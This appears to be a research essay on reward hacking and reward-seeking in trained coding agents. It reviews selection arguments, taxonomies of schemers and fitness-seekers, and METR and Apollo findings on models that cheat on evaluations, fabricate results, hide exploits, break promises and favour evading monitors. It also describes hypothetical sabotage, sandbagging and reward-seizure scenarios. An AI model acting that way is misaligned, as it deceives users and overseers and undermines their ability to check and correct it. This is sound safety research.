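Gupta and Joshi also report controlled arithmetic experiments in which the grader wrongly passed answers containing a trigger that was easy to produce. When the trigger was the word "python", the model ended up correctly solving 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. The damage depended on the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the model initially used it, which is roughly what the equation for z gives while p is small.

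In the same experiments the model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Honest attempts at the arithmetic often succeeded, so using that trigger probably scored lower on average than doing the sum. In our example, an exploit that worked half the time and otherwise scored 0 would still beat H, because H scores nothing on the faulty tasks. Exploits are most attractive where honest attempts fail, whether because the test is faulty or because the problem is very hard.

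Whether a policy finds an exploit is partly luck. If p is exactly zero, it stays at zero under the equation, as Rad and colleagues note, and a small p can have nearly the same effect. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions in which the policy comes close to the best one in 100 steps. When two of the starting probabilities, 0.05 and 0.01, are swapped, the policy needs more than 7,000 steps to get away from an inferior action.

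Exploits show the same unevenness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model graded another model's mathematics. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the graded model found that it could submit an empty answer and settled on this within about 170 steps. A language model is unlikely to start with p at zero for an exploit as simple as special-casing a test, since some of the code it has read does this. For more elaborate exploits, p may start much lower.

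The example simplifies credit assignment by giving G a single parameter, so every exploited test strengthens the same disposition. A network might instead learn fifty unconnected tricks, one for each kind of faulty test. If each kind turned up in 0.1% of tasks, each trick would have a gap of 0.001, and getting from 0.1 to 0.5 would take about 13,300 units instead of 266. The agent would slowly acquire fifty habits, which could hardly be called a disposition to exploit errors. An agent might also pass a faulty test because it misread the question, and the update would then strengthen the misreading.

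The 5% figure is invented, but systematic errors are easy to find in real graders. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a wrong patch that still passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of software repairs. Some language models used as graders will approve a response that consists of a single colon. Errors can also grow during training. One grader without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The effects aren't always serious, though. In another study, tests that let some wrong programs through inflated the reward in training but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

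### Reward and what goes with it

People often argue that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner accepts that training selects for such agents but denies that we can infer from this what they want. His counterexample is evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (an organism's success in spreading its genes, including through relatives) but did not produce organisms that try to maximise it.

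This refutes the idea that reward-seeking follows from selection alone, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. Turner says the selection argument would be too weak on its own even if training did produce reward optimizers.

Turner adds that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever goes along with it. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Then training selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward. He sees no reason for training to favor an agent that seeks reward over one that simply wants to reach the goal.

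He chose this case for simplicity, and the "if and only if" rules out grader errors. If the test is faulty, the agent can get the reward without doing the task, or do the task and get no reward.

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between selection *for* a trait and selection *of* a trait makes it easier to say what changes. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully (Sober 2010, *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*). Selection *of* a trait means only that individuals with the trait are fitter on average than individuals without it (Sober 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*).

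Sober's illustration was a child's toy, which *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. When you shake it, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the lowest level. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. Luque objects that this makes selection look like a filter, when one type can also take over by multiplying faster than another, without anything being removed. Training is closer to this second process, since it shifts probabilities within one policy.

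A harder case is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. In a book attacking the theory of natural selection, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that selection can't favour pumping over thumping if every organism with one trait has the other. Sober replies that which trait selection favours is a question about causes, so it has an answer even when the traits always occur together. In principle, we could find the answer by stopping hearts from pumping while they went on thumping, or muffling them while they went on pumping, and seeing which organisms did worse.

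A faulty test is an intervention of this kind. When the tests are correct, doing the task, passing the tests and earning reward all go together. The median exercise separates doing the task from passing the tests, and the reward depends on passing. So training selects *for* passing the tests, and there is only selection *of* doing the task. This was already true on tasks with correct tests, because the user's satisfaction affected the score only through the tests, but the faulty test makes it visible.

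When the grader is a person, training selects for looking successful. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a setting in which a customer-service agent has to give each customer a link to rate it. They count it as gaming if the agent leaves out the link more often for a hostile customer than for a friendly one, which would raise its average rating without improving the service.

In the median exercise, the same code passes the tests and earns the reward. Agents with different motives would all add the extra line, so they would all get the same score and outscore H. Training on this exercise weakens the disposition the developers intended, but it doesn't necessarily replace it with reward-seeking.

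Turner expects that before an agent comes to pursue reward, it will settle on pursuing something that has accompanied reward in the past. If the graders are sound, that could be the task, as he hopes. If they make mistakes, his reasoning suggests it could be passing the tests, which would be bad for the user even if he is right that the agent won't pursue reward.

### Ignorance, habit and knowledge

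An agent that returns 2 because it believes that 2 is the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is mistaken about medians, so it isn't an example of knowing but not caring. The selection claim still covers this agent, because its program scores 1 and the update strengthens whatever produced the program. So the claim doesn't by itself establish a gap between knowing and caring.

G is different because its definition includes recognising the faulty test. To do that reliably, the agent has to work out that the right answer is 2.5 and notice that the test expects a different one. It then uses this knowledge to decide when to depart from the task. An agent can follow a rote habit, such as copying in the expected output whenever a test fails, without knowing the right answer.

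Training will sometimes favour G over the habit, and the same arithmetic shows when. Suppose the agent with the habit also copies in the expected output on some tasks with correct tests, where further hidden tests catch it and it scores 0 when an honest program would have scored 1. If this happens on more than about 5.3% of those tasks, the losses outweigh the gains from tasks with faulty tests, and the habit does worse than H. G avoids the losses because it can tell faulty tests from sound ones. A monitor increases G's advantage, since an agent that knows what the user would object to can avoid the most obvious exploits. Under these conditions, training rewards the agent for knowing what people want and for acting against it in selected cases. This gap between knowing and caring can arise without a desire for reward.

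If the agent can see every test and nothing penalises hardcoding, this pressure is absent, and a crude habit does as well as G. Gupta and Joshi mention a logic benchmark in which models are told to find a general rule but are checked only on the labels they predict. Trained models often listed the labels without finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Those figures don't show whether the models knew they were avoiding the task.

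One way to tell whether gaming is instinctive or deliberate is to give a model more time to think. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues argued that extra reasoning should let a model reconsider instinctive gaming but might increase deliberate gaming. All six models they compared gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of them. This is weak evidence that the gaming is deliberate. But two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting, which looks more like instinct. Gaming is probably a mix of the two that varies with the model and the task.

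Their data-entry setting produced a clearer case. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise a set of articles, but one of the files was empty. The model read the code that would check its work, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article. It had the relevant facts but, from the user's standpoint, acted on the wrong ones.

### Cheating by frontier models

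METR's *Progress Report* (2025) summarises what METR learned from its June 2025 study, in which o3 repeatedly admitted that its plan didn't fit the user's intention. The report attributes the cheating to misalignment, because the models know that the behaviour is "not in line with user intentions, and cheat anyway". This is a direct statement of the gap between knowing and caring, though it's a little stronger than the details support, since on some tasks o3 maintained that its gaming was acceptable.

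The report also describes METR running an AI agent on a few real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. An agent trained on those tests would get full marks for work that a human reviewer would send back, even if it never tried to cheat.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a project by a participant in a short AI safety course, independently repeated one of the o3 experiments. o3 gamed the task in all ten runs, according to a language model that judged the transcripts. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but a more situational instruction cut the gaming to three runs in ten. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the disposition to game the task depends on the kind of situation the model takes itself to be in. There were also signs that o3 was aware of being in an evaluation.

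A year later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as expected. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

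The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR trusts neither number, but the difference gives some idea of how much undeserved credit the model would get from a grader that couldn't detect the cheating.

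METR warns that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often models cheat. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post, though it says the review changed none of its conclusions.

These are tests of finished models, so they show a disposition but not where it came from. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which attributes the model's habit of special-casing tests at least partly to reward it earned for special-casing during training. Anthropic, which had access to the training, is therefore reporting an instance of the selection claim in a real system. The team's comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning also fit that claim, but models may instead learn to game tests from training on honest solutions. In that case the updates would still have produced the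 disposition, though not by rewarding exploits.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also raises a worry about penalties. Penalising the exploits a monitor catches leaves the others with their full reward, so training favours exploits the monitor misses. METR was reassured that the model's bad behaviour was fairly overt, and it approved of OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

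## Motives that score the same in training and differ afterwards

Suppose training has made strategy G common in our coding agent, so it recognises faulty tests and writes programs that pass them. We can predict fairly well what it will do on exercises like the ones it trained on, but what it does elsewhere depends on why it games the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. As long as the coin stayed there, the developers couldn't tell from the agent's score that it wasn't pursuing the coin.

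### Six motives on one chain

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, divided trained systems by whether they play the training game, meaning that they understand the process training them and deliberately aim to do well by it. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, extended Carlsmith's list in January 2026 in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. He places motives along a chain of causes and effects. For the median exercise, the chain looks like this:

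the agent adds the extra line → the tests pass → the agent earns a reward → an update strengthens whatever produced the line → that pattern still drives behaviour once people are using the system → it has some power over what happens later

The motives aim at different parts of the chain, but any of them can lead the agent to add the extra line.

A *habit bundle* is a set of separate tendencies that each happened to score well, with no single goal behind them. Mallen calls it a kludge. Our agent might copy in the expected output when a test fails and praise the user's plan when the user seems proud of it, with nothing connecting the two habits. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that always marks difficult tests so that the testing software skips them. It could do this without any general drive to get reward.

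An agent that *seeks to look successful* wants its work to look good to whoever checks it, and it needn't have any idea of reward. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, thinks current models do something like this, and he mainly blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He isn't sure how much of the problem better grading would remove. Mallen lists a similar AI, which thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has learned in training that the user wants whatever gets rewarded. One of Turner's readers suspected something very similar of models like o3, that their idea of "the task" had moved towards what gets reward.

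*Reward-seeking* means choosing actions because they lead to reward. Carlsmith means reward on the current episode, and compares such a system to an employee who simply likes getting good performance reviews. Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single conversation. If developers ask the agent to check its finished code for cheating, and reward the checking separately, the checking is a new episode. A reward-seeker would then have a reason to report the line it added ten minutes earlier.

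A narrower version wants reward for the current action only. In the simplest algorithms, an update strengthens each action in proportion to its *return*, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + ...

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the agent writes a plan, then the code, then a summary, and gets a single reward of 1 at the end. With γ at 1, all three steps have a return of 1, so wanting return on the action and wanting reward on the episode lead to the same behaviour. Now suppose developers also score the plan for how thorough it looks, and set γ to 0. The return on the first step is then the plan's score. An agent that cares only about the current action will write the most thorough-looking plan it can, even if that plan makes the code harder to get right. Developers of language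 models usually give one reward at the end, so this difference would seldom show up in training.

An *influence-seeker* wants to be the pattern that drives the system's behaviour after release, and will give up reward if that helps it stay. Mallen calls reward-seekers, return-seekers and influence-seekers *fitness-seekers*, because they all want either selection itself or something that leads directly to it.

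A *schemer* performs well in training to gain power that it can later use for a goal the trainers didn't intend. In the most common account, it scores well because it expects that training would otherwise change its goal. Carlsmith imagines that your employer has wired your brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make you a better widget engineer, while you'd rather compose music. You might engineer widgets as well as you can, hoping the machine will leave your love of music alone. He isn't sure this would work, since the machine would keep adjusting you however hard you tried.

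A schemer wants influence as a means to some further goal, which could be almost anything, including reward. Carlsmith counts a system as a schemer if it wants as much reward as possible over all time and plays along in training to get the power to secure it. An influence-seeker wants influence for its own sake and typically doesn't look beyond the period in which developers are choosing what to keep.

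The list excludes an agent that simply does what the user asked, because strategy H loses points on every faulty test. Carlsmith describes a "training saint", which pursues, for its own sake, the thing that training rewards. He takes "the thing being rewarded" to include whatever the same reward process would reward in other circumstances, and our ten tests reward only programs that return 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. By that definition, a saint trained on the median exercise would also add the extra line instead of simply doing what the user asked.

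### Why training can't separate them

An update depends on what the agent did and how it scored. We can replace G and H in the worked example's equation for z with two of these motives. If the agent writes the same code on every training task whichever motive it acts on, both motives earn the same average reward, so z doesn't change and more training of the same kind favours neither. Something other than reward must then determine which motive the agent ends up with. Mallen calls this "implicit priors", which include factors such as how simple a motive is.

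The motives score exactly the same only in an idealised case, and Mallen says "approximately". A habit bundle loses points on tasks its habits don't fit. A schemer that hides an ability from its developers scores lower on the task that would have shown it. Many training algorithms also limit how far a single update can change an action's probability, usually to around 20%, so beyond some point a higher return doesn't strengthen the action further. An agent that gambles on enormous returns may then do slightly worse than one that aims directly at staying in the system.

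Developers could add training tasks on which the motives lead to different behaviour. If our agent has a habit of special-casing every failing test, developers can add hidden tests that catch it, and updates will weaken the habit. Carlsmith expects this approach to work also on goals that are easy to separate from reward, such as curiosity, since developers can set up a case where following curiosity scores badly.

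Training an agent out of bad behaviour doesn't fix reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker does whatever the new training rewards. Højmark and colleagues point out that such training might change only the system's beliefs about what graders reward, leaving its preferences unchanged. The same goes for a schemer that is still pretending to cooperate. In both cases the developers would see the bad behaviour disappear, just as they would if they had fixed the agent.

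### Four tests for the coding agent

To tell the motives apart, we need situations that training didn't cover. Mallen makes a comparison with people's desire for status. Evolution shaped that desire long before prestigious job titles or social media followings existed, but people with a stronger desire for status now pursue both.

The predictions below apply Carlsmith's and Mallen's reasoning to the coding agent, supposing that it has each motive in pure form.

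| Motive | The grader is gone | Reward without doing the task | Open offer of control over its reward | Long project with real resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit bundle | Same habits, wherever the usual cues appear | Takes it only if it resembles a trained trick | No particular interest | Brings its habits along, with no overall plan |
| Looking successful | Does well whatever someone might see | Takes it if the result would pass for success | Unclear, probably declines | Rosy reports, hidden problems |
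| Reward on the episode | Unclear | Takes it | Accepts, if it believes the offer | Depends on how long it thinks the episode is |
| Reward on the action | Unclear | Takes it if this action gets the credit | Accepts, if it believes the offer | Little planning across steps, unless the steps cooperate |
| Influence after training | Behaves as if developers might look | Takes it unless that could get it removed | Declines | Works well to stay in use, may want more later |
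| Scheming | Behaves well unless sure nobody will find out | Takes it if that helps it survive training | Probably declines, depending on its goal | Works well and waits, or quietly sabotages |

Suppose we give the agent the median exercise without tests and truthfully tell it that nobody will score the result. If it has a habit bundle, it will probably write a correct function, because there is no expected output to copy. If it seeks to look successful, it will probably do the same, because a correct median looks right, but on a bigger job it might neglect the parts the user won't check. An influence-seeker or a schemer would consider whether developers might look at the work anyway.

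Nobody knows what a reward-seeker would do without a grader. Højmark and colleagues say that the approval it was tracking is then undefined. Mallen returned to the problem in May 2026 in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* and named three possibilities. The agent might act as though it could still be in training, fall back on its other drives, or start reflecting on what it really wants, with unpredictable results.

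The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how far it acts as though it were in training. Suppose it values pleasing a grader at 1 and giving the user a correct function at 0.1. It has the faulty test in front of it but thinks there is only a 2% chance that this is training. If it weights its desire for reward by that chance, the extra line is worth 0.02 to it, so it writes the correct function. If it *conditions* on being in training, meaning it acts as though it were in training however unlikely that seems, the extra line is worth 1, so it adds the line.

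Mallen gives a reason to expect conditioning, which is that it should help an agent score better in training. An agent that doesn't condition will slack off whenever it wrongly concludes that training is over. But this pressure may be weak. If nothing in training looks as much like real use as real use itself does, an agent that doesn't condition may never slack off in training, even though it will afterwards.

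Carlsmith adds other ways a reward-seeker could generalise. It might care about what the graders of 2023 would have thought of its work and keep trying to please them after developers have replaced them. He thinks this less likely than following whichever graders are in use, since training would correct an agent that kept to the old ones. The reward-seeker might also care about the reward it will actually receive, in which case it could try to get its episode included in training. He calls the subject extremely messy and would rather have experiments.

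For the second test, suppose the exercise is too hard for the agent, but it notices that a bug gives full marks to an empty file. It has never seen this bug or anything like it. A habit bundle has no habit that covers the bug, so it will probably keep working on the exercise. A reward-seeker will submit the empty file. An agent that seeks to look successful might prefer to submit something that looks like a program, because anyone who opened an empty file would notice. A schemer might also submit the empty file to avoid a low score, unless it expected someone to find out.

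An experiment by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI gives some evidence of how a real model makes this sort of choice. They used a late checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of o3, from a run that included no safety training. They trained copies of it on invented documents about what OpenAI's graders reward and what its leaders want. One copy's documents said that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while leaders demand honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The copy that had learned that graders reward finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that they reward honesty.

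The 87% is close to how often the model broke its promise before it read any documents. The 9% is more striking, because the documents that led to it also said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. If a fixed habit of finishing tasks explained the promise-breaking, the rate shouldn't have depended so much on what the model believed about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, describes a user asking a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The team picked that example by hand, so it shows only that this can happen. Neither result distinguishes reward-seeking from scheming, because the team's definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes systems that follow the grader for some further purpose.

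In the third test, developers sincerely offer the agent full control of its own training process in an isolated computer. Carlsmith calls this an honest test because it doesn't depend on deceiving the system. A reward-seeker should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers won't release it afterwards, since it doesn't care what happens after the episode. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting could get it removed.

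According to Carlsmith, a schemer is harder to predict than a reward-seeker because developers don't know what it wants, and so don't know what to offer it. If they offered it free use of a secure computer cluster, the cluster might be useless for its goal. The schemer might also want the cluster but decline the offer because it expects to get much more by staying hidden.

An honest test may fail because the agent doesn't believe it. Developers could interrupt the agent as soon as it touches its reward and train it not to do so again. If they do this often, a reward-seeker may learn to decline genuine offers. Mallen also notes that an agent that got through training by pursuing reward has never had to distinguish getting reward from surviving selection. When it first has to choose between them, it may choose survival, and so turn out to be an influence-seeker.

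Accepting the offer is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but declining is hard to interpret. Turner's trash robot would decline because it cares about trash, but a schemer would also decline, to wait for a better chance.

Finally, a company might have the agent rebuild all its software over six months, with passwords to its servers and a budget to spend. An agent with a habit bundle will apply its old habits to a job they don't fit, and probably make a mess that nobody planned. An agent that seeks to look successful may send cheerful progress reports that leave out the problems. Mallen thinks such concealment can grow, because an agent that has covered something up then has a reason to hide the cover-up.

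A reward-seeker's behavior depends mainly on how long it thinks the episode is. If it gets a score for each day's work, it has little reason to prepare anything that would help it only months later. Carlsmith says it might even report other AIs' plans to take control, if reporting them brought more reward within the episode. If it gets one score for the whole project, it has time to secure a high score by other means, such as interfering with the people who decide the score. An episode can also turn out longer than developers intended. For example, an agent that wants the number recorded in a database never to change has a reason to guard the database indefinitely, so Carlsmith advises care about editing old rewards.

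An agent that cares only about its current action has even less reason to plan, because a single action can't achieve much. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, because an agent that eventually controlled the reward could easily reward its earlier actions that had helped. Even a slight inclination to do so might be enough for the agent to cooperate across its actions.

An influence-seeker would do good work on the project so that the company keeps using it. A schemer might do the same for months. Carlsmith worries that it could also do things that would help it only much later, such as leaving security holes in the new software, or performing badly on purpose to hide what it can do. A reward-seeker has no reason to hide an ability when developers can check the result and reward it. But a schemer would lose a lot if it were discovered, and Carlsmith thinks a cautious one might try nothing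 until it was extremely confident. Until then, it would look like a reward-seeker.

Mallen doesn't expect real systems to have motives as clear-cut as these, and some of the tests would work better than others on mixed motives. Suppose our agent mostly wants reward but also cares slightly about having power in the long run. On the honest test, the immediate reward would outweigh the slight interest in power, so the agent would look like a pure reward-seeker. On the long project, leaving a security hole might barely reduce its reward, so the slight interest in power could be enough to make it leave one. A slight wish to be helpful could matter in the same way. If the agent doesn't condition on being in training, it might do better work once it believes nobody is scoring it.

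### What happens to motives after training

All four tests assume that the agent keeps the motive it had when training ended. Mallen's model explains motives by whether they cause their own selection, and he says its biggest gap is that it leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its motives and changes them. He says such reflection might be the dominant cause of what AIs end up wanting. He also says the model omits many of the particular ways a motive could arise in training.

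Reward-seeking may be especially unstable under reflection. Reward is a clear goal on a coding exercise, but it's much less clear what a reward-seeker should want if it has full control of the reward process. Mallen also expects long-term goals to tend to win out over short-term ones when a system has both, because an agent that wants reward now has little reason to make sure it still wants reward next year. He is less sure in a footnote, because changing an agent's motives also has short-term effects, so its short-term motives might resist the change.

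Mallen also says that his model leaves out culture. Much of what people want comes from ideas they pass to each other rather than from selection in our ancestors' environment. He expects AIs' motives to be shaped in a similar way once AIs are coherent and stable enough, particularly if copies can communicate, keep memories, and continue learning while in use. At present they tend to become incoherent over very long stretches of work, and their errors often accumulate.

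In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen describes how a motive could spread. One copy of an agent, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious job, starts to pursue a long-term goal. It leaves notes in a shared memory file or a codebase, and other copies read them and take up the goal. This could happen even if copies like the first are very rare, because only one has to start it. His real example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. That shows an odd trait spreading between copies of a system in use, but a name is much easier to pass on than a long-term plan, and reward-seeking played no obvious part.

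## Whether training tends to produce reward-seeking anyway

If two motives lead to the same score on every training task, more training can't favour either. But a reward-seeking agent, which habitually asks how its work will be graded, might score slightly higher on hundreds of different tasks, whereas a trick for one kind of task helps only with that kind. In that case, training would tend to produce reward-seeking, so defenders of the relocated argument wouldn't have to assume it.

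*Physics of RL* (2026), a forum post, uses a small mathematical model to explore when training would produce reward-seeking. Its author had worked on a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which reward-seeking reasoning emerged without anyone training for it, and wanted to know whether that was a quirk of one training run. The post defines a "reward-seeker" as an AI that habitually reasons about wanting reward across many kinds of task and acts on that reasoning, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

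### Practice and transfer

On some attempts, with probability p, our coding agent thinks about how the grader will score its program and aims for that. On the rest it relies on what it has learned about this kind of exercise. Its average reward is

E[R] = pS + (1 − p)L

S is the average reward when the agent reasons about reward, and L is the average when it doesn't. The post calls these the reward-seeking skill and the local skill, and it calls S − L the *skill gap*. The update rule from the earlier example, with S and L in place of R_G and R_H, gives

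dz/dt = p(1 − p)(S − L)

where z again controls p. The difference from the earlier example is that both skills now improve with practice, and the agent practises each one only when it uses it. An agent that reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts gives its local skill 99% of the practice. If each skill is a sigmoid of its own parameter, as p is, the same rule gives

dx/dt = a · p · S(1 − S)

dy/dt = b · (1 − p) · L(1 − L)

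where x controls S and y controls L. The constants a and b are *learnabilities*, which set how fast each skill improves for a given amount of practice. Both skills can eventually reach 1, so the agent could learn to do the task perfectly with or without thinking about reward.

Suppose the agent starts with p at 0.01, a reward-seeking skill of 0.9 and a local skill of 0.1, and for simplicity the reward-seeking skill stays fixed. If b is 1, the local skill reaches 0.9 while p rises only to about 0.011. The two skills are then equal, so updates no longer favour thinking about graders. If b is 0.01, p passes one half while the local skill is still about 0.11. From this starting point, reward-seeking takes over only if b is below roughly 0.1. It can also take over without a head start in skill, if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to overtake the local skill early on.

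Developers train on many kinds of task at once, and researchers call each kind, together with its grader, an *environment*. What a network learns in one environment partly carries over to others, which the post calls transfer. In its simplest version, all the environments are alike and learning in each adds a fixed fraction to learning in every other. Suppose the tendency to think about graders carries over at a strength of 0.1 and local skill doesn't carry over at all. With N environments, the tendency grows 1 + 0.1(N − 1) times as fast as it would in one, while each local skill grows no faster than before. The post calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the *critical diversity*. With the starting skills above and b at 1, it comes out like this:

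| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Critical diversity |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 88 |
| 0.001 | 937 |
| 0.0001 | 9,409 |

Below the first row, each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires about ten times as many environments. The post reports the same pattern for its own settings, which appears as a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. If this is right, a model that almost never thinks about reward could still become a reward-seeker once developers train it on enough different environments.

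The paper also simulates up to 10,000 varied environments, with learning carrying over best between similar ones. Reward-seeking still increased with diversity, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill. The paper rescales these simulations to make them comparable, so only the slopes are meaningful.

### Arithmetic transfers too

The table assumes that local skill doesn't transfer, and the results are very sensitive to this. Suppose local skill transfers at a strength of 0.05, half that of thinking about graders. Then adding environments can at most double the relative speed of reward-seeking. An agent that starts at 0.01 needs it to be nearly ten times as fast, so in this case reward-seeking never takes over, however many environments developers add. If the two transfer equally well, adding environments makes no difference. The post's simulations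 were more favorable to reward-seeking, presumably because their environments varied.

A commenter considered defining reward-seeking as whatever generalises across environments, but rejected the idea because arithmetic probably generalises very well and isn't reward-seeking. Someone replied that the same is probably true of most of the abstract reasoning skills developers want. This seems to me the weakest point of the model as an account of language models, whose useful abilities are mostly not local. For example, reading a specification carefully helps our coding agent on nearly every programming task.

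The same commenter wanted the model to account for how much the network has to learn. If a network has to learn a separate local skill for each environment, and one habit of thinking about reward would do the same job, the habit is less to learn, and training should converge on it whatever the starting probability. But if thinking about reward only works on top of a local skill, it's one more thing to learn, and the network would do better to keep improving the local skill. The author's refinement favours reward-seeking, because it lets local skill raise the score of attempts that reason about reward. Thinking about the grader won't help an agent that can't write a median function, so some dependence of this kind is likely. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

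Aiming at the tests would create the largest skill gap when the tests are faulty, or when the instructions leave out something the tests check, such as the exact output format. Better graders and clearer instructions would therefore reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking, though developers who train on thousands of environments will not get all of them right.

The author admits that several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. The model classifies every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and it adds up transfer effects as though they never interfered with each other. The author suggests testing it with small experiments in which researchers set the skill gap and the starting probability, then train on one environment and on many. The author thinks it would be hopelessly difficult to estimate these quantities from existing training runs.

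A reward-seeker in this sense isn't necessarily dangerous. One commenter described a health app trained on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, which might seize control of its reward signal, force the user into endless exercise, or suggest helpful routines. The author replied that the helpful app could also be a reward-seeker. For instance, when no grader is present, it might work out what a good grader would reward.

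### Why Turner raised his odds

In the toy model, the starting probability matters as much as the number of environments. In another toy model, from Geodesic, a group interested in what models are like before heavy reinforcement learning, the strategies a model tries first can determine what it learns.

Turner's 2025 follow-up to *Reward is not the optimization target* gives three reasons to think reward optimization is more likely now than he thought in 2022. Two of them amount to a higher starting probability. The main reason, which led him to withdraw part of his 2022 argument, is that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes thinks about reward from the start, updates can strengthen those thoughts.

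Another reason is what he calls self-fulfilling misalignment. Models are trained on a lot of text in which smart AIs are always trying to get reward. If a model thinks of itself as a smart AI, it may behave the same way.

His remaining reason is that getting AI systems to do what people ask has turned out easier than he expected. Someone who wanted a reward optimizer could probably just tell a language model to prioritise reward, or train it on data produced under that instruction. This makes it more likely that somebody could build such a system on purpose, but it is little evidence about whether ordinary training produces one.

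Turner still predicts that training won't "spontaneously" produce a reward optimizer, and he made this into two forecasts with conditions. For the first to resolve yes, a peer-reviewed paper, a major developer's technical report or a credible replication must describe a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three requirements:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time across diverse kinds of task.
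- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or from demonstrations of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second forecast is about whether reinforcement learning alone is responsible, rather than stories about AI. It resolves yes only if the first does. Researchers must also replicate the result in a model that had read nothing about AI, show that it survives a reliable method of removing stereotypes about badly behaved AIs, or credibly trace the behaviour to the dynamics of reinforcement learning.

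### Reward in o3's reasoning

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, prompted *Physics of RL*. It examined o3 partway through training, and an appendix records the reward-seeking reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced where such reasoning came from. They compared checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant only to make the model more capable, before any safety training.

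*Metagaming* here means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, by analogy with a player who uses knowledge from outside a tabletop game. It became more common over the training run, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. Explicit reasoning about reward also rose, and the model more often searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase in metagaming, because on a task where the model could falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

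In one example, the model had filled in a private survey and had to give a copy to a safety review board. The board would deny it upgrades if its answers looked too power-seeking. The model considered which answers would "maximize final reward" and said that "we only care about grade for this conversation". This is very close to Carlsmith's description of a system that wants reward on the episode.

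The researchers also report that successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments during this period. If thinking about graders had spread only because it helped the model exploit their mistakes, we might expect more successful exploits. The low rate better fits the account in *Physics of RL*, in which the habit spreads because it helps a little in nearly every environment. But the researchers didn't vary the number of environments, so the run doesn't test the paper's prediction about diversity. The habit may also have spread as a by-product of something else that training rewarded.

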